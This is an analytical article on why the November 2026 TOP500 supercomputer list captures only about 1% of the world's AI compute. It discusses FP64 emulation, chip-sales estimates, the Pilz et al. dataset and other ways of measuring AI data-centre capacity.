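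Google publishes no FP64 speed for the TPU v7, and its TPUs are designed for low-precision work, so a TPU cluster would have to do most of an HPL run on its CPUs or emulate FP64 in software. The same probably applies to Amazon's Trainium2. Weak FP64 is therefore a strong explanation for the absence of Pryor and New Carlisle from the list. It is a weaker explanation for Abilene's absence, because about a quarter of the AI compute there appears to come from chips other than B300s, and it doesn't explain the absence of the many H100 clusters that companies built in 2023 and 2024.

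FP64 speed has not simply fallen with each new chip. Rubin recovers most of the FP64 speed that the B300 lost, but one of AMD's newest AI chips, the MI455X, has only 5 teraflop/s of FP64, down from 78.6 in the MI355X.

### Could software make up for the missing hardware?

FP64 emulation produces 64-bit results on low-precision hardware. The main methods are named after Katsuhisa Ozaki. The older one, Ozaki scheme I, cuts each 64-bit number into seven or eight short slices that 8-bit hardware can handle. The chip multiplies the slices of one matrix by those of the other, and the software scales the results and adds them up. With eight slices per matrix, this could take 64 multiplications, although the software can skip those too small to affect the answer.

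Ozaki scheme II needs fewer matrix multiplications. It first scales the numbers to integers, then replaces each integer with its remainders after division by several small numbers, no two of which share a factor. To multiply 17 by 23, one could use 7, 11 and 13 as divisors. The remainders of 17 are 3, 6 and 4, and those of 23 are 2, 1 and 10. Multiplying them in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 391, which is the product of 17 and 23. Only this last step involves large numbers. To reach FP64 accuracy with 8-bit integer arithmetic, the scheme needs 15 or 16 divisors and one matrix multiplication for each.

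On a B300, emulating FP64 with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, works better than emulating it with integers, because NVIDIA also cut the chip's integer speed. Matsuoka calculates that a B300 could reach at most about 135 teraflop/s of emulated FP64, more than a hundred times its native speed. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested real chips and found that FP8 emulation on a GB300 could match a B200's native FP64 if the matrices had at least 8,192 rows and columns. HPL's matrices are far larger. On that evidence, 100,000 B300s with emulation might score 3 exaflop/s or more.

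Emulated FP64 needs more memory than native FP64 and can be less accurate. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that it needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much memory for matrices with 40,960 rows and columns. The HPL matrix already takes up most of the memory, so the operator would have to choose a smaller problem or process the matrix in smaller pieces. When the researchers rescaled matrices so that their entries differed enormously in size, native FP64 gave the same product as before, but the emulated product diverged from it. HPL's random entries are all of similar size, so an emulated run would probably pass the accuracy check.

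Emulation would still break the TOP500's rules. The ban on emulation "using integer arithmetic" plainly covers the integer versions of both schemes. The FP8 version is less clear, because its multiplications are floating-point operations. But the TOP500 also requires the calculation to be in FP64, and an FP8 run would do almost none of its multiplications in FP64, so the rules probably exclude it too.

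Researchers disagree about whether the TOP500 should accept HPL results that rely on emulated FP64. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that FP8 hardware can do most of the matrix work in scientific computing at FP64 accuracy, under certain conditions and with some exceptions. If so, a machine that solves the equations correctly this way arguably deserves credit. Świrydowicz and colleagues reply that emulation helps only programs dominated by large, dense matrix multiplications, which they put at less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which competes with NVIDIA, but their point about HPL is sound. HPL is almost the ideal case for emulation, so allowing it could put a cluster of B300s at the top of the TOP500 even if the same chips ran many scientific programs slowly.

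## How far the list understates AI compute

The 500 machines on the November 2026 list scored a combined 19.57 exaflop/s. About 500,000 H100s would match that total if each contributed as much as those in Eagle did to its score. The world's AI chips probably amount to between 30 and 70 million H100-equivalents, so the list represents about 1% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 2%.

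### The world total

Epoch AI's first worldwide figure, published on 8 January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the AI chips sold or delivered so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The list's figure of 500,000 is about 3% of 15 million, but the list dates from November 2026 and the chip total from around the end of 2025.

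Epoch AI later estimated that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had about 16 million running. The November 2025 list totalled about 14.9 exaflop/s, equivalent to 380,000 H100s at Eagle's performance per H100. The list therefore corresponded to 1.9% of the H100-equivalents bought and 2.4% of those running.

The stock has more than doubled since. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives computing capacity growth of 2.6 times a year, which would turn 20 million into about 46 million by mid-November 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would give 57 million. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, used Epoch AI's data to report that just over 60 large sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or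 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of 44 million four months before the list came out, but this may be too high because some of those sites were still under construction.

With the estimate of 46 million, the list's share is 1.1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Applying that factor to 46 million gives the range of 30 to 70 million, which also covers the other two estimates.

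### Converting the list into AI chips

The figure of 500,000 H100s is uncertain too, partly because many machines on the list have no AI chips. ServerNews counts accelerators in 291 of the 500 systems. The other 209 include LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, which together scored 2.64 exaflop/s. The remaining 207 scored at least 0.59 exaflop/s in total, because the lowest score on the list is 2.857 petaflop/s. Leaving out all 209 reduces the list's total to at most 16.3 exaflop/s, or about 420,000 H100s.

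HPL and H100-equivalents also measure different arithmetic, so converting HPL scores to H100-equivalents can overstate or understate a system's AI compute. Frontier's HPL score equals that of about 35,000 H100s, but its roughly 38,000 AMD chips are an older model with a fifth of an H100's 8-bit speed, so it has only about 7,400 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's measure. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has an HPL score equal to that of about 3,500 H100s, but its 4,088 B200s are worth about 9,300 H100-equivalents. Old accelerators are common on the list and B200s are still rare, but B200 clusters will affect the total more with each edition. A range of 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents for the whole list allows for errors in both directions.

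Dividing the low end of that range by 70 million gives 0.4%, and dividing the high end by 30 million gives 2%, so the world has between 50 and about 230 times as much AI compute as the list contains.

The list amounts to a small share of the world's AI compute even when some chips are excluded from the total. Leaving out chips still waiting for installation makes only a modest difference. If four fifths of the stock was running, as at the end of 2025, the central estimate rises from 1.1% to 1.4%. The total also includes chips in small sites and chips that answer users' requests rather than train models. Both can reasonably be counted, since about 75 H100s on one network can reach 500th place and a chip's usual work doesn't affect its HPL result. Even compared with the 12 million H100-equivalents in the large sites alone, the list would amount to only 2.5% to 5%.

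The list understates AI compute partly because it has only 500 places. If every owner submitted every cluster, the entry threshold would rise steeply and most clusters would still be missing. The 500-place limit doesn't explain the absence of the very largest clusters, which would take the top places if submitted.

### Looking for the largest sites by name

A simpler test is to look for large AI sites on the list, which requires no conversion between HPL scores and AI chips. None of the seven large American sites already discussed, from the original Colossus to Colossus 2, has a TOP500 entry. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, is also missing. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the campus has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

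Eagle, the largest commercial AI entry on the list, has just under 1% of the compute of Colossus 2, and El Capitan has about 3%. Even if Colossus 2 were ten separate clusters of equal size, each would have about ten times the compute of Eagle's entry.

### A dataset built to fill the gap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues, attempted to compile the list of AI supercomputers that the TOP500 doesn't provide. Its introduction says that the TOP500 and MLPerf both rely on voluntary submissions and so lack the data for a reliable analysis of trends. An appendix covers the TOP500's limitations for AI supercomputers.

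The researchers ran automated Google searches and checked existing compilations, then looked up each candidate's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. Their main sources included company announcements and TOP500 entries with many graphics chips. To qualify, a machine had to have chips suitable for AI training, be on one campus, and have at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI system when it began operating. They found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025. Eagle easily met the 1% threshold in 2023, but a new cluster of the same size would narrowly miss it today if Colossus 2 counts as one system.

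Even this search found only an estimated 10 to 20% of the AI supercomputer capacity that existed in March 2025. Coverage varied widely by company, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. The dataset also includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Yet the machines it lists in the United States, China and the European Union already had a combined capacity of about a million H100-equivalents, twice that of the entire TOP500 twenty months later.

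Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. If the dataset's low coverage distorts these percentages, it probably understates the shift, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The TOP500's coverage is weakest for company-owned machines, the part of the field that has grown most.

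Summit, the leading AI system of 2019, had a 16-bit speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, not the 3.5 × 10¹⁹ given in a footnote to the study. The main text says that Colossus, at 2.0 × 10²⁰, was over 50 times as fast as Summit, which is true only with the smaller figure.

### The gap is growing

Pilz and colleagues found that the ten fastest AI supercomputers became 2.5 times faster each year between 2019 and 2025. They contrast this with the TOP500's top machine, which Benhari and colleagues found became 1.45 times faster each year from 1994 to 2023. Over six years, the first rate multiplies speed by about 240 and the second by about 9.

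The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since one is for 16-bit arithmetic and the other for FP64, and chip designers have put much of their effort into low precision. But the number of chips in the leading AI systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so these systems would have outpaced the TOP500's historical rate even if the chips had never improved. Much of this is due to money, since spending on the hardware of a leading AI system nearly doubled every year, while the government budgets behind most top scientific machines rose slowly.

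The contrast has become sharper since the study. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s, and LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s two years later, an increase of only 12% a year. The largest AI site in February 2025 had 200,000 H100-class chips, while the largest in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, a sevenfold increase in 21 months.

The list's total also grew slowly, by a factor of 1.31 in the year to November 2026. Without LineShine, which supplied almost half of the increase, the factor would have been 1.16. Over a period of the same length, the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times, according to Li. Li also says the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips have improved more at this work than in arithmetic speed. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much faster useful AI capacity is growing than the list's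 total.

Growth in AI compute has slowed since 2023, however. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 the factor was roughly 6, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap between AI compute and the list would keep widening even if AI compute grew at a fraction of its present rate.

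The fastest newcomer to the November 2026 list was HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, which scored 342.6 petaflop/s and ranked 12th, according to ServerNews. Its score equals that of about 8,800 H100s. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in a single quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is about four times the combined computing power of the whole TOP500.

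### Why so few new systems?

The list had 27 new systems (5.4%), a record low, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The Next Platform (2025) reported 45 a year earlier.

In *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), the Russian publisher Open Systems reported that the organisers noted a shift in supercomputing towards "AI factories", an industry term for data centres that train and run AI models. It reported that they also described a move from record-setting machines to systems that do large volumes of work for many users. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also linked the low turnover to hyperscalers' demand for AI hardware.

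This explanation is plausible and fits Epoch AI's ownership figures. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft is the only one of the five with a machine in the TOP500's top ten. But the list can't be used to confirm that growth has moved to AI factories, because most of their owners don't submit results. The low turnover could also have other causes. ServerNews reads it as a sign of a mature market, and centres that keep their old machines for an extra year or two would also lower turnover, even without competition from AI.

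The bottom of the list has kept improving despite low turnover. The score needed for 500th place rose by 7.3% in six months, and the number of systems with accelerators rose from 275 to 291. Smaller centres are still buying AI-capable hardware, but too little to have much effect on the world total.

### What the list still records well

The TOP500 ranks machines by HPL, and its editors never set out to count AI compute. They aren't at fault for leaving it out, but the omission matters to readers who use the list as a measure of national computing power. The blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, for example, compares each country's share of the list's total score with its share of world GDP, although it also warns that the list badly understates China.

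Comparing countries by their TOP500 machines can mislead about AI compute. China holds first place with a machine that has no AI accelerators, while one of its largest AI data centres has less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest American one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Germany, Japan and Britain own prominent scientific machines but are marginal in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues.

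The list remains valuable for scientific computing, and one of its strengths is that its main scores are measured, which is rare in data on AI. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their advertised peak speed, so it would rank Core42's Maximus-02 above Nebius's ISEG2, although Maximus-02 was slower on HPL. A chip count also wouldn't reveal a bad network or frequent crashes.

The list has used the same kind of test since 1993, so readers can compare machines built decades apart, while Epoch AI's sales figures go back only to 2022. The list also covers public machines well, at least outside China, because governments have little reason to hide most of their scientific computers. The top five machines all belong to public centres.

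### Other ways of counting AI compute

Chip sales give the most complete total. Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. It is most confident about NVIDIA, which publishes a lot about its sales, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. The count covers only NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it misses smaller makers. It also includes chips that haven't been installed yet and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired, though Epoch AI thinks retirements matter little while the stock is growing so fast. The bigger limitation for comparison with the TOP500 is that sales figures don't show which chips share a network, so they don't show how large individual clusters are.

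OpenAI has reported about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the TOP500's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix NVIDIA was selling.

The total depends heavily on how much power each H100-equivalent is assumed to use. The estimates imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the capacity of 2023, but only about 1 kilowatt for what OpenAI added in 2025, because newer chips do more with the same power. If the 2025 additions had been as inefficient as the older capacity, the total would be a little over 1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.7 million. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI mostly rents its chips, so adding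 its figure to those of its cloud providers would count the same hardware twice.

Satellite images and building permits can be used to find AI data centers even when their owners disclose nothing. They are also the best way to find out where compute is located, which sales figures don't show. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data of 18 November 2026, shows 76 large sites in operation and 20 under construction. But this method finds mainly very large sites, and in July the sites Epoch AI had found held only about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

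Images also show little about the chips inside. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI equipment, but they had to rely on Huawei's documents to judge what kind of servers the buildings contained. The campus probably has other users, so some of that power may not go to AI. An HPL score from Horinger would show how fast at least one machine there can run in FP64, but researchers would still have to work out its AI speed from the type and number of chips.
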